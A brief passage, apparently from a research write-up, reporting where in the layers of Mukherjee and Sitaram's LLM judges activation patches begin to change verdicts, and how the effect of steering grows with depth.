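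The middle layers matter in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges, where patches start to change verdicts a little past the halfway point. But this is only where the effect begins, and they note that a decision may form gradually over several layers. The effect of steering grew with depth, from 0.13 at 20% of the way through the layers to 0.47 at 50% and 1.70 at 90%.
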